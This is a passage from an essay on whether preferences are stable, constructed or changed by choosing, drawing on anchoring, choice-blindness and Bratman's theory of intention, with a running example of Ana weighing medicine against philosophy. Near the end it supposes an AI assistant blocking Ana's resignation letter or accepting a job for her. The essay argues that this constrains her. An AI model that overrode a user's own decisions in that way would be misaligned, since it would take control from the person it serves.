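The researchers suggest that people have a range of acceptable prices. Someone might be sure to buy a bottle of wine for less than $5 and sure to refuse it for more than $30, with no settled answer in between. If she happens to agree to $25, she will then offer more than $25 for a better bottle. Her later choices are consistent with the first because she remembers it, so she could pass Samuelson's consistency test even though her first answer was arbitrary.

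To make sure people knew what they were pricing, the researchers also played them an unpleasant noise and asked how much they would need to be paid to hear it again. People who had first considered an offer of 50 cents asked for about 60 cents on average, and those who had considered 10 cents asked for about 40. Nine rounds of pricing did not close the gap. In another version, the starting number affected the price people asked but not where they ranked the noise among other annoyances, such as missing a bus.

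The findings about ordinary goods have not held up well. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, gave students random numbers and asked them about similar products. This time the fifth with the highest numbers offered $28 for a keyboard and the fifth with the lowest offered $31. They found only very weak effects in a version with selling prices and none in a version with lotteries. The replication took place in a laboratory rather than a classroom and used some different goods, so the original effect may depend on details of the setting. Maniadis and two other colleagues repeated one of the noise experiments in 2014 and again found a weaker effect than the original.

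These replications make it hard to believe that a random number can usually triple what people will pay for a keyboard. They are much weaker evidence against the general view that preferences are constructed, because the reversals between choosing and pricing have persisted through far more attempts to remove them.

### Does experience discover preferences or create them?

Charles Plott, who had failed to eliminate the reversals in 1979, later proposed the discovered preference hypothesis. On this view, people have stable preferences but need practice and feedback to work out how to act on them in an unfamiliar situation. Their early answers are unreliable but improve with experience. This fits well with the markets in which reversals faded.

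Experience seems to make preferences steadier. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, had students learn about annoying noises that differed in loudness, length and payment. Some students only read descriptions, some listened, and some chose between noises. Preferences settled fastest among students who had to make difficult trade-offs. Hoeffler and Ariely think people construct preferences when they are new to something, such as first-time parents choosing a pushchair, and have more stable preferences later.

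A preference that becomes stable with practice may not have existed all along, because people's choices should stabilize whether they are discovering a preference or constructing one. The two accounts differ on whether people with different starting points should settle on the same value. If people are discovering a value they already have, the effect of an irrelevant starting number should fade with practice.

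Ariely and colleagues tested this by auctioning the right to be paid for hearing the noise. Over nine rounds, bids converged within each group, but the groups that had started with a high number did not converge with those that had started with a low one. Their bids for a 60-second noise averaged $2.11 and 67 cents respectively. Unless the two sets of groups happened to contain very different people, bidders were learning to agree with each other rather than discovering what silence was worth to them. Given the weaker replications, this is suggestive rather than decisive. Harsh penalties for inconsistency have a similar problem as evidence for Plott's view, because they give people a reason to become consistent whether or not they have discovered anything.

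The marketing scholar Itamar Simonson defends earlier preferences in another way, arguing that people have inherent preferences that can lie dormant until some experience brings them out. Someone who has never tasted cilantro may already be disposed to hate it, and no menu description will make her enjoy it. This explains why some new products succeed and others fail however sellers present them. But a disposition to dislike cilantro is not yet a ranking of cilantro below parsley. Ana may likewise be disposed to find hospital work exhausting, which would matter a great deal to her happiness but would not give her a preference between the jobs today.

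### When it is sensible to be influenced by the question

McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2018) argue in *Constructed Preferences, Rationality, and Choice Architecture* that constructed preferences can be rational, although psychologists often treat them as irrational. In their view, rationality does not require a person to have a ready-made value for every possible object, and she can construct one sensibly.

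In one experiment, people set salaries for one or both of two programmers. One had better grades and had written 10 programs in an unfamiliar computer language. The other had worse grades but had written 70. People who saw only one candidate offered more if it was the one with better grades, while people who saw both candidates offered more to the one with more experience. Someone who has never heard of the language can't tell whether 10 programs is a lot, and seeing the number 70 helps her judge, so the apparent reversal may not be a change in preference.

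The wording of a question can be informative too. People tend to describe a treatment by its survival rate when it saves more patients than usual, so a patient who hears about survival has some reason to think well of it. When researchers block such inferences, the effect of wording shrinks. McKenzie and colleagues therefore propose asking whether a change in preference matches a reasonable change in belief, instead of expecting preferences never to change with the question.

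This explains some of the evidence against stable preferences, but probably not the bets. Omar already knows the odds and the prizes, so he learns nothing new about them when he is asked for a price. People also learn little about a keyboard from their social security numbers. Even where McKenzie and colleagues are right, people are still constructing preferences, though they are doing it well.

### The search for a true preference beneath the errors

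Many behavioural economists accept that people's choices are inconsistent, but hope to work out what people would choose if they made no mistakes. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticise this approach, which they call "preference purification". They argue that it treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that psychology gives us no reason to believe in this inner agent.

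Suppose a woman takes cake when the cafeteria puts it at the front and fruit when the fruit is at the front. She may know everything relevant about both, reason flawlessly, and still want whichever she sees first. If so, she has made no mistake that we could correct to find out which one she "really" prefers.

The interviews with Lichtenstein and Slovic's students suggest that purification works for some people. One student admitted that he had forgotten about the odds when he set a price, an ordinary mistake. Purification is harder for the two students who understood the inconsistency and stood by both answers. To say which answer was the error, an economist would have to assume something about what they wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann found the same problem for AI systems.

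### Changing one's mind about who gets a kidney

People also give different answers to the same question. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as how many children depended on them, how many years they stood to gain, and whether they had committed violent crimes. Each session had 60 questions, six of which came up twice, with the details rearranged so that people would not recognise them.

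The 404 people who completed at least three sessions had all passed attention checks. On average, they changed their answer to a repeated question between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the question. They did so more often when the patients' advantages were more evenly balanced, and somewhat more often when they took longer to decide.

If these changes were only noise, an AI could average the answers to find the person's settled view. Some of them look like noise, because a person who finds two patients almost equally deserving might answer either way on a given day. But there are signs of real change. Keswani and colleagues fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session, and a person's models agreed less when the sessions were further apart, though the trend was weak. Many people also came to rely more on the one feature they considered most important.

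An AI should follow these people's later answers if they had worked out what matters to them, but their earlier answers if they had grown tired of the kidney questions. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell which happened from choices alone and need to ask people for their reasons. AI systems trained on a person's own answers made errors about 16 percentage points more often for people whose answers and models were both unstable than for people who were stable in both.

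The study covered at most two weeks, and the participants were ordinary people making hypothetical decisions. Transplant doctors might be more consistent. But on the hardest questions, a model that predicted someone's answer on Monday could be wrong about the same question on Thursday, even if its description of her was accurate on Monday.

### Which preferences are unstable

Unstable answers are good evidence that a person lacks a precise ranking of the options, but poor evidence that she has no preferences at all. The students who could not decide what a keyboard was worth had little trouble ranking it above a trackball, and the people in the kidney study mostly gave the same answer each time, especially when nearly everything favoured one patient.

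People's preferences are also more consistent when they have something outside the question to compare the options with. The 22 studies in *Why Context Influences Preferences...* show this for goods with familiar prices. In one study, 43% of people chose three macarons in a week over two immediately, but 88% chose the three when both deliveries were about a year away. When people instead said what they would pay, 76% valued the three macarons more when the deliveries were soon, and 88% did when they were a year away. Thinking about prices probably reminded them that three macarons cost more than two. Market prices don't help when they don't reflect the difference between the options, as with blueberry and cherry yogurt.

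Prices are more stable than choices for macarons, but they seem to be the main source of inconsistency for bets, so neither way of asking gives more stable answers in every case.

Ana has many stable preferences. However she is asked, she will probably say that she prefers either job to unemployment, and the hospital job with an extra $500 to the same job without it. But she has no market price to help her compare treating patients with writing philosophy, and she has never done either for a living. If there are any options she hasn't ranked, they are probably the two jobs the hospital wants her to choose between by Friday.

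## Does choosing something make a person like it more?

Suppose Ana picks medicine, and a year later she is sure it was the better job. She may have found that she enjoys the work, but many psychologists think that choosing medicine would have raised her opinion of it even if she had learned nothing new. Dan Ariely and Michael Norton argued in a 2008 paper that actions create preferences as well as reveal them. If so, economists who infer a preference from one choice and use it to predict the next have a problem, because the first choice may have changed the preference they were trying to measure.

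### Brehm's experiment

Jack Brehm ran the first test in 1956. People rated a set of household objects, chose between two of them, and then rated all the objects again. The second time, they tended to rate the chosen object higher than before and the rejected one lower. Psychologists call this the "spreading of alternatives". Over the next fifty years, they found it repeatedly with foods, posters, political candidates and jobs. The effect was usually larger when people had initially rated the two options about equally.

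Brehm's experiment may be weaker evidence that choosing changes preferences than it appears. In *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, Chen and Risen argue that the ratings in it would spread even if nobody's preferences changed.

### How fixed tastes can seem to change

Suppose Mei always likes one poster 7 out of 10 and another 6 out of 10. Each time she rates a poster, she is equally likely to give its true score, one point more or one point less.

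A researcher wants to give Mei a hard choice, so he looks for two posters that she rated equally. These two can tie only if she underrates the first and gives both a 6, or overrates the second and gives both a 7. The two cases are equally likely, so when the posters tie, each has an average rating of 6.5. Mei then chooses the poster she really likes more, and later rates both again with new random errors.

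| | Poster she chooses | Poster she rejects |
|---|---|---|
| True liking, which never changes | 7 | 6 |
| Average first rating, when the two tie | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Average second rating | 7 | 6 |

The first ratings tied by accident, and the accident is unlikely to happen twice. The chosen poster can therefore seem to have gained half a point and the rejected one to have lost half a point, even if Mei's liking for them hasn't changed. If she picked the poster she liked less one time in five, the average gap between the chosen and rejected posters would still be 0.6 points, down from 1.

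In *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, Izuma and Murayama (2013) simulated thousands of experiments on imaginary people like Mei. The ratings spread apart after hard choices and barely moved after easy ones, a pattern psychologists had taken as a sign of real change.

Chen and Risen also offered a proof that fixed tastes and noisy ratings always produce spreading. Alós-Ferrer and Shi show in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* that the proof is wrong. The result holds when the first ratings are equal, as Mei's were, but if they are far enough apart, noise can bring them closer together instead. They still consider Brehm's design flawed. They think the older findings probably reflect something real, though most of those experiments used options with similar ratings, where noise can produce spreading even if tastes are fixed.

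To measure the problem, Chen and Risen had 80 students rank 15 art prints twice and choose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth. Half of the students chose between the two rankings, and the other half chose after the second. From the first ranking to the second, the chosen and rejected prints moved apart by an average of 2.20 places among students who chose between rankings and 1.75 places among those who chose afterward, which is not a significant difference. Choosing cannot have caused the 1.75-place change, because those students had not yet chosen when they ranked the prints again.

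In a second experiment, with 100 students who knew they would receive the print they picked, the averages were 1.94 and 0.94 places. This time the difference was close to significant (p = 0.06), so choosing may have had some effect of its own.

The students who chose last provide good evidence for the evidential view. Their choices indicated which way their rankings had already moved, so the choices must have reflected something about their existing tastes.

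### Choices that could not reflect a taste

The same flaw can affect experiments without ratings. In a 2007 study, four-year-olds chose between two of three stickers that they seemed to like equally. They then chose between the rejected sticker and the third one, and took the rejected sticker only 37% of the time. This could happen even if rejecting a sticker didn't make them like it less. Suppose a child has a slight, fixed ranking of stickers A, B and C. If she picks A over B, her ranking is probably ABC, ACB or CAB. C beats B in two of these three, so she should take B only about a third of the time.

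One solution is to have people choose without knowing what the options are. Egan, Bloom and Santos (2010) tried this with children and gave capuchin monkeys the illusion of a choice. They concluded that choosing induces preferences. Izuma and Murayama object that the children's second choice was also blind, so it could not show what they preferred.

In *Do Decisions Shape Preference?* (2010), Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan ran a better version with 21 adults, who rated how happy they would be to take a holiday in each of 80 places. The researchers then told them that the study was about subliminal decisions and that the names of two places would flash on the screen too fast to see, but showed only strings of symbols such as "%^!x". Participants pressed a button to choose left or right, and then saw which place they had supposedly picked.

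Participants later rated the places they had "chosen" higher than before, while their ratings of the rejected places did not change. In two further experiments, a computer openly picked the places at random, and ratings did not change significantly. But the effect of blind choice was weak, as the difference between the changes for chosen and rejected places fell short of the usual standard of statistical significance. The cover story also suggested that button presses expressed a hidden preference, which may have affected how participants interpreted those presses.

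Babies seem to respond to their own choices too. *When Not Choosing Leads to Not Liking* (Silver, Stahl and colleagues, 2020) reports seven experiments with 189 infants too young to talk. After picking one of two objects, the infants tended to avoid the other later. According to SciTechDaily, they no longer did so when the researchers chose which toy the baby would play with. That comparison alone would not satisfy Chen and Risen, since a researcher's pick reveals nothing about what the baby likes. But Silver and colleagues conclude from all seven experiments that the infants' existing attitudes to the objects do not explain the results. If they are right, choosing can change preferences in people with little experience of making decisions and only a rudimentary idea of themselves.

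### People who were wrong about what they chose

In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2013), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 40 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed participants the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. In some trials, the experimenter used a card trick to secretly hand over the other photograph instead. Participants detected no more than a third of these swaps, and usually gave reasons for preferring a face they had just rejected. The researchers call this failure to notice "choice blindness".

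Participants later saw the same pairs again, with no tricks. Without a swap, they chose the same face as before 93% of the time. After a swap, they did so only 57% of the time. When they had failed to notice the swap the figure was 44%, so they now usually chose the face they had originally turned down. (The 57% is the safer figure, because people may be more likely to miss a swap when they had little preference to begin with.)

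Johansson and colleagues tested whether people just came to like a face because they had looked at it for longer. They gave another group extra time with either the chosen or the rejected face, without misleading anyone. Looking longer at the rejected face did not make people significantly less consistent.

Johansson and colleagues conclude that preferences change because people believe they have made a choice, rather than because of the act of choosing. They acknowledge that their experiment does not rule out another explanation. Participants had also explained why they liked the face, and giving reasons may have helped to persuade them.

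### How large the effect is and how long it lasts

*Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) combined 43 studies designed to avoid the flaw, with 2,191 participants in total. It found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.32 to 0.49, and no evidence that the effect came from null results going unpublished. With an effect of this size, a random person who had made a choice would, about 61% of the time, show more spreading than a random person who had not.

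This is strong evidence that choosing has some effect, and that older studies exaggerated it. An earlier review of studies with Brehm's design put the average effect at 0.61. Izuma and Murayama got 0.26 from the first four corrected studies, so the best estimate has risen since. That estimate still depends on the corrections having worked, and Izuma and Murayama found weaknesses in several of the early corrections.

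There is much less evidence about how long the change lasts. In *Is Choice-Induced Preference Change Long Lasting?*, Sharot, Fleming and colleagues (2012) asked people to rate holiday destinations again two and a half to three years after a set of hypothetical choices. Participants still rated the places they had picked in hard choices higher than they had before choosing. But the follow-up had only 18 participants, only nine of whom had made their own choices the first time.

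The other nine had seen a computer choose for them, and made their own choices at the end of the study. The researchers used these late choices to estimate how far ratings would have spread anyway. Izuma and Murayama doubt that this works, because choices made years later may not accurately reflect what people liked at the start. They add that the researchers did not report a significant difference between the two groups after the delay.

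Studies over shorter periods disagree. *When Flexibility Is Stable* (Coppin, Delplanque and colleagues, 2012) found that choices between smells still affected how pleasant people found the smells a week later. But *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, an experiment in Singapore that successfully repeated the trick with faces, found no remaining difference in ratings after two weeks. The effect of a single choice therefore plausibly lasts for days, but nobody has convincingly shown that it lasts for years. A real career is different because Ana would live with her choice every day and could keep finding reasons for it.

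### A test with real money

Most of these experiments used hypothetical choices or asked people how much they liked things. In *Does choice change preferences?*, Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021) tested whether choosing a lottery makes people more likely to choose it again when money is at stake. They committed to a method and a standard for success before collecting any data.

Participants first chose between a target lottery and one that was plainly worse or plainly better. They then chose between the target and a rival lottery that was neither plainly better nor plainly worse. Here is one of the eight sets.

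| Lottery | Larger prize | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 32% chance of £4.70 | £1.50 |
| Plainly worse than the target | 27% chance of £4.70 | £1.50 |
| Plainly better than the target | 37% chance of £4.70 | £1.50 |
| Rival | 38% chance of £3.70 | £1.70 |

Anyone who likes money should take the target over the plainly worse lottery and reject it for the plainly better one. The researchers randomly assigned which of these alternatives each person saw, so they could control who chose the target without deceiving anyone. Because the first choice had an obvious answer, it revealed nothing about how the person felt about risk, which avoids Chen and Risen's objection.

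The researchers analysed 586 people, after excluding 132 who had picked a plainly worse lottery at least once. People who had chosen the targets later picked them over the rivals an average of 6.05 times out of 8, compared with 6.02 times for people who had rejected them (p = 0.37) and 6.06 times for a separate group who had never seen them before.

This is good evidence that merely choosing something does not make people noticeably more likely to choose it again, at least with small lotteries. The researchers could have missed a very small effect, since they had wanted 650 people in order to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations.

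The result does not contradict Enisman and colleagues, because the first choices involved no trade-off. Someone who takes a 32% chance of £4.70 over a 27% chance of the same prize gives up nothing, whereas Ana gives up a great deal whichever job she takes. Alós-Ferrer and Granic say that they did not test choices like hers, and that economists still need a good way to do so.

### Why choosing might change preferences

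The oldest explanation is cognitive dissonance, which Leon Festinger proposed in 1957. On this theory, people feel uncomfortable when what they have done conflicts with what they think. If Ana takes the hospital job, she has to accept its long shifts and give up the pleasures of philosophy. She can feel better by deciding that the shifts are not so bad and that philosophy was overrated. This would explain why hard choices change people's preferences, while choices between a good lottery and a worse one do not.

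Daryl Bem offered a different explanation in 1967, called self-perception theory. We often work out what other people like by watching what they do, and Bem thought that we learn about ourselves in the same way. Alós-Ferrer and Granic give the example of a shopper who remembers buying a shampoo but can't remember whether she likes it. She has forgotten that she was in a hurry or that it was on offer, so she infers that she must have had a good reason and buys it again. She treats her own choice as evidence of a preference, just as an economist would, and creates a preference by doing so.

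Dissonance and self-perception are hard to tell apart by experiment. Both can explain why blind choices change ratings and a computer's random choices do not. Johansson and colleagues favour self-perception, partly because they found in other work that people's pupils widened when they noticed a swap but not when they missed one. This suggests that people who missed the swap felt no conflict to resolve.

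The two theories might make different predictions about Ana's AI. Suppose it accepts the hospital job for her because it predicts that she would choose it. If dissonance requires her to have acted, she has no decision to justify, so her liking for medicine should not rise. But if she infers her tastes from evidence and trusts the AI, she may learn as much about herself from its forecast as she would have from her own choice. The computers in Sharot's experiments chose at random, so people could learn nothing about their tastes from those choices.

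A newer explanation is that people's preferences change while they are still deciding. Lee and Holyoak (2023), in *Transient Value Refinements During Deliberation Facilitate Choice*, tested this with 178 people and pictures of snacks. As usual, people rated the snacks, chose between pairs and rated the snacks again. But some also rated both snacks in each pair while they were deciding, and these ratings had already spread apart before they reported a choice. Larger spreads went with faster and more confident choices, and the ratings moved partly back afterwards.

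Lee and Holyoak think that a hard choice prompts people to think more carefully about each option, which makes the difference between them clearer. If so, relief from discomfort after the choice cannot fully explain why people like an option more once they have chosen it. Ana might come to prefer medicine on Thursday night while imagining a day on the ward, and on Friday she would then report a preference she had formed by thinking about the choice.

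In *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making*, Zylberberg, Bakkour and colleagues looked for similar changes over a long series of choices. Thirty people said how much they would pay for each of 60 snacks, up to $3, and then made 210 choices between pairs. They chose the snack they had priced higher only 64% of the time. The researchers predicted the choices better when they assumed that each choice raised the value of the chosen snack and lowered the value of the rejected one, by an average of 18 cents.

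The 18 cents might not all be real change. As Chen and Risen's point implies, the same assumption could improve predictions even if people had fixed tastes but misjudged their prices at the start. Better evidence comes from pairs of snacks that appeared twice. People were more likely to repeat their choice when the two appearances were close together, which suggests that their preferences drifted during the session.

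Zylberberg and colleagues suggest that people construct values as they deliberate, and that what comes to mind also affects later choices. Seeing chips might make someone realise that she wants something salty, so she picks the chips and then picks pretzels a minute later. Her first choice would predict the second without causing it, because both came from the same craving.

### Liking an option and having a reason for it

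These experiments make it likely that hard choices change what people like, although usually not by much. This supports the view that choices help cause preferences, but it does not establish that choices partly constitute them.

A false memory of choosing medicine could in principle make Ana as devoted to it as a real decision would. Johansson's card trick did something similar on a small scale, when people who wrongly believed they had chosen a face came to prefer it.

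On Chang's view, a commitment adds a reason whether or not the person comes to like the option more. A baby who loses interest in a rejected toy has presumably not committed herself to the other one, and Ana could commit herself to her patients without enjoying the work any more than before. So Alós-Ferrer and Granic's result would not refute the constitutive view even if it held for every kind of choice.

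## What does an intention settle that preferences leave open?

When Ana accepts the hospital's offer on Friday, she may not like medicine any more than she did on Thursday. But she now intends to be a doctor, so she can stop considering which job to take and work out where to live. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, the philosopher Michael Bratman (1987) argues that intentions like this one are basic to how people organise their lives.

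### Why people settle matters in advance

People have limited time and information, and they need to coordinate with others and with their future selves. On Bratman's account, they cope by settling some questions early and leaving the details for later. Ana might decide on medicine in the spring, an apartment in the summer, and a bus route the night before she starts.

Her intention to be a doctor gives her problems to solve, such as how to get a licence. It also rules out options that conflict with it, such as teaching a philosophy seminar on Tuesday mornings. She doesn't have to weigh the seminar against her whole career, because she has already settled that she will be on the ward then.

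Intentions can only play this role if they meet certain demands. Verbeek's *On the Normativity of Intentions* illustrates these with a plan to phone a colleague. If the caller knows that his colleague is too ill to answer, his plan is inconsistent with his beliefs. If he never charges his phone, he fails to take the means to his end. If he keeps reconsidering whether to call until the day is over, his plan is not stable enough. New information can still be a good reason to reconsider a stable plan. Bratman's *Planning and the Stability of Intention* emphasises that people often leave a plan alone out of habit, without deciding whether to reconsider it.

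Rationality requires intentions, but not desires, to be consistent. Ana can want both jobs while knowing she can't have both, but she can't rationally intend to take both. Some philosophers have tried to reduce intentions to combinations of desires and beliefs, but Bratman rejects this approach in *Two Faces of Intention*.

An intention also differs from a prediction. In *Decisions, Reasons and Rationality*, Cullity (2008) distinguishes between planning *from* an outcome, which means assuming it will happen, and planning *towards* it, which means trying to bring it about. If Ana expects to be exhausted in her first month at the hospital, she can plan from that by turning down invitations, but she will not stay up late to make it happen. Likewise, when the AI tells her on Monday that she will choose medicine, she can plan from the forecast without yet aiming to become a doctor.

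One rival theory holds that people with incoherent plans merely have inconsistent beliefs about what they will do. According to a review of Bratman's 2018 book *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Bratman replies that people can be mistaken about their own intentions. Their beliefs may then be consistent while their plans are not, and we would still call such people irrational.

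### How Ana could drift into a loss

The preferences that make Ana's choice hard can also cost her money. Suppose both employers are patient. In May she accepts the hospital job with the extra $500 a year, and then she changes her mind twice.

| Month | Ana gives up | Ana takes | Does she prefer what she gave up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Medicine with the extra $500 | Philosophy | No |
| July | Philosophy | Medicine without the extra $500 | No |
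| Overall | Medicine with the extra $500 | Medicine without it | Yes |

Each swap is permissible, because Ana never gives up a job she prefers to the one she takes. But she ends up with a job she likes less than the one she had in May, and over thirty years the difference comes to $15,000. Omar could lose money because he had contradictory preferences, ranking each of two bets above the other. Ana's preferences are consistent, but they don't rank medicine against philosophy, so they neither favour the swaps nor rule them out.

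John Broome describes a grimmer case, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* retells. God commands Abraham to sacrifice his son Isaac on a mountain. Broome assumes that submitting to God and saving Isaac involve such different values that neither option is better and they are not equally good. Abraham sets out, but turns back at the foot of the mountain. Both decisions seem defensible, yet he would have done better to refuse at the start, because he has badly damaged his son's trust.

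An intention can prevent such losses. If Ana treats her decision in May as settled unless she finds a problem with it, she will not reopen the question in June, and the worse offer in July will not tempt her.

She could also protect her salary just by remembering her past options and refusing any job worse than one she has already given up. That rule would stop her from returning to medicine on worse terms. But if the hospital kept matching its old offer, she could still spend her thirties alternating between the ward and the seminar room, losing no money but never getting far in either career.

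### Policies and a life over time

It is less clear why Ana should stick to medicine if she does think again in June and still prefers neither job. Bratman (2017) discusses this problem in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, using Sartre's student, who has to choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French. Suppose he decides to stay, but later changes his mind and leaves to fight, although he still thinks neither option outweighs the other. He acts on something he values each time, so he governs himself at each moment. But Bratman thinks the student governs his life over time less fully than if he had stuck to his first decision.

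Bratman compares a person who carries out a plan to a group acting together. When several generations build a cathedral, the first builders rely on later ones to continue their work, and the later ones build on what they inherit. In much the same way, Ana can continue in September what she began in May.

In his later work, Bratman also gives an important role to policies, which are general intentions about how to act or deliberate. He calls policies about how much weight to give a consideration "self-governing policies". Ana might adopt a policy of giving her patients' needs more weight than her own prestige. She could still crave prestige, but she would have settled how much the craving should count when she chooses a specialty or considers moving to another city. For Bratman, a person's plans and policies help determine "where she stands", a phrase he takes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt.

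A long-term plan can survive changes to its details. Bratman's example is a law student who switches from criminal law to tort law but still intends to earn the degree.

Bratman acknowledges a limit to this account. Even if Ana cares about governing her life over time, that concern, like the extra $500, may count in favour of medicine without settling the matter. Bratman can explain what she loses by switching, but he cannot guarantee that she will have stronger reasons to stay.

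Tenenbaum, in *Minimalism about Intention*, doubts that intentions for the future create any special requirement to persist in them. He imagines judging several holiday destinations equally good, deciding on Paris, and buying a nonrefundable ticket a few days later. The ticket gives him an ordinary reason to go. Before he buys it, he thinks, it may be sensible not to keep reopening the question, but if he does reopen it, he is free to choose somewhere else.

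Tenenbaum can still criticise Ana for drifting. He regards long projects as actions that take a long time, so he could say that someone who keeps leaving medicine is going about becoming a doctor badly. The dispute is whether her intention adds anything to that criticism. An intention to take a holiday probably adds little, but a career requires many years of effort before most of its rewards arrive, and it is hard to see how Ana could organise those years without treating some questions as settled.

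### Can an intention justify a bad act?

A simpler explanation would be that deciding to practise medicine gave Ana a new reason to do so. Most philosophers who write about intention reject this because of the bootstrapping objection, which holds that people cannot create a reason to do something merely by intending it. In Verbeek's example, a man intends to poison his rich uncle for the inheritance. If intentions were reasons, he would now have a reason to buy poison.

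*The Bootstrapping Objection* (Piller 2013) quotes a milder example from Broome. You decide to go to Paris because you weighed the pros and cons wrongly. Suppose the reasons against going add up to 10 and the reasons in favour to 9. You notice the mistake before you have invested anything in the trip, so you should change your mind. But if the decision itself added 2 to the case for going, you ought to go after all, just because you had mistakenly decided to.

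Broome (2005), in *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?*, explains how intentions can matter without being reasons. Rationality requires that if you intend an end, you also intend whatever you believe is necessary to achieve it. A man who intends to poison someone, and believes he must buy poison to do it, can meet this requirement by giving up his plan, so it does not follow that he has a reason to buy poison. Broome argues that a reason to do one of two things is not always a reason to do each of them. Someone could avoid hunger this afternoon by eating the lunch in front of him or by killing himself, but his reason to avoid hunger gives him no reason to kill himself.

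However, Broome's requirement does little to stop Ana from drifting, because in June she can satisfy it by dropping her plan to be a doctor along with everything she intended to do to achieve it.

Cullity points out that a decision can take a reason away. He imagines choosing Tasmania over Melbourne for a holiday, although neither is better. If a friend then offers him spare maps, he has a reason to take the one of Tasmania but not the one of Melbourne. Deciding has not made Tasmania more attractive, but he has a decisive reason not to visit both places, so now that he is going to Tasmania, he no longer has a sufficient reason to go to Melbourne. Ana can ignore advertisements for philosophy jobs on the same grounds. But Cullity assumes that he will carry out his decision, so his argument cannot show that he should stick to it.

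Piller thinks the bootstrapping objection fails. People create reasons by making promises, and he finds it no more mysterious that they can create them by forming intentions. He excludes irrational intentions, such as the one to go to Paris, to avoid justifying bad acts. Ana's intention would pass this test because she had good reasons for either job.

He also gives a case in which an arbitrary decision seems to create a reason. You have to give a benefit to one of two equally deserving people, so you decide to toss a coin and assign heads to the first person. You could just as well have assigned heads to the second. But once the coin lands heads, you have a strong reason to give the benefit to the first.

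Both of Piller's comparisons involve other people, who could complain that you had broken a promise or cheated in a lottery. If Ana changes her mind before she tells the hospital, nobody has a similar complaint. Piller's argument shows that people can create reasons by their own acts, but not that forming a private intention is one of those acts.

Brunero writes in *Intentions and the Bootstrapping Objection* that Thomas Scanlon and Chang take a middle position, in which intentions make this kind of difference only when a person already has sufficient reason for more than one option. This position would cover Ana but not the poisoner. Brunero argues that a new version of the bootstrapping objection applies even to this position.

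### The toxin puzzle

People also cannot form an intention just because it would be useful to have one. Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, imagines a billionaire who shows you a toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. He will check your intention with a reliable brain scanner. Once you have the money, you are free to change your mind and keep it without drinking the toxin.

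You would happily be ill for a day to become a millionaire. But you know that by tomorrow afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking the toxin won't change that. If you expect to skip the drink for that reason, you do not now intend to drink it. The contract rules out tricks such as hiring a hypnotist to implant the intention or a hitman to kill you if you don't drink.

Kavka concludes that intentions are "only partly volitional". People's beliefs depend on evidence, so they cannot believe something just because believing it would benefit them. Their intentions similarly depend on reasons for the act itself, and they have no reason to drink the toxin.

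David Gauthier and Edward McClennen argue that it is rational to drink the toxin. In their view, a rational person deliberates in whichever way serves her best overall, and someone who sticks to useful plans ends up a million dollars richer. Many philosophers find this hard to accept, because by the afternoon drinking the toxin will only make her ill for a day.

Bratman wants to explain why people should stick to some plans but not to the plan to drink the toxin. Suppose you resolve in the morning to have only one drink at a party, but once you are there, you would rather have several. You will be glad the next day if you keep that resolution, whereas you will regret drinking the toxin. Bratman thinks that a plan like this extends to how you will look back on it, so caring about governing your life over time can support refusing more drinks without supporting drinking the toxin.

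Unlike the person with the toxin, Ana has good reasons to take either job and can decide on either. But she could not decide on medicine on Wednesday just to sleep well if she planned to change her mind on Thursday.

### Could an AI keep the plan for her?

MDWiki's *Michael Bratman* traces the "belief-desire-intention" model used in artificial intelligence to Bratman's work. An AI assistant could do much of what Bratman thinks intentions do. It could remember Ana's decision, find the forms for her licence, decline invitations that clash with her shifts, and refuse to reopen the question in June unless something had changed. Much simpler arrangements already help people keep to their plans, such as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of a workplace scheme that puts part of each month's pay into a retirement fund and charges a penalty for withdrawing it.

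Ana would avoid the loss from drifting just as reliably if the AI chose medicine by tossing a coin and then held her to it. So that loss gives her a reason to have the question settled, but not a reason to settle it herself.

Holding someone to a plan is different from helping her govern her own life. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Bratman calls this successful self-management but not self-governance, because the ropes prevent Ulysses from governing himself while the Sirens sing. An AI that blocked Ana's resignation letter in June would constrain her in the same way. She would still be governing herself if the AI instead reminded her why she had chosen medicine and then sent whatever letter she wrote.

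An AI could also help Ana form an intention by changing her reasons. Suppose the billionaire dropped his ban on outside help. If an AI would fine Ana two million dollars for not drinking the toxin, she would have a reason to drink it and could intend to. If it would instead pour the toxin down her throat, she could be certain of swallowing it without intending to drink it. The AI would guarantee that she swallowed the toxin in both cases, but she would earn the million only in the first.

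An AI cannot form Ana's intentions for her, and this affects what she does as well as what she thinks. *Intention and Prediction in Means-End Reasoning* (2020) argues that a reason to take the means to an end is a reason to take them for the sake of that end. An AI that expects Ana to choose medicine could rent her an apartment near the hospital on Monday. The apartment would be just as convenient as one she had found herself, but she would not yet have done anything in order to become a doctor.

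She might not have to do much to form an intention of her own. If the AI accepted the job on Thursday night, she could think it over on Friday morning, agree, and start planning her life around the hospital. The intention would then be hers, even though the AI had sent the letter. If she instead turned up each morning only because the AI had booked the taxi, she would have a job and a schedule but no intention of being a doctor.

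## Do people make themselves who they are by deciding?

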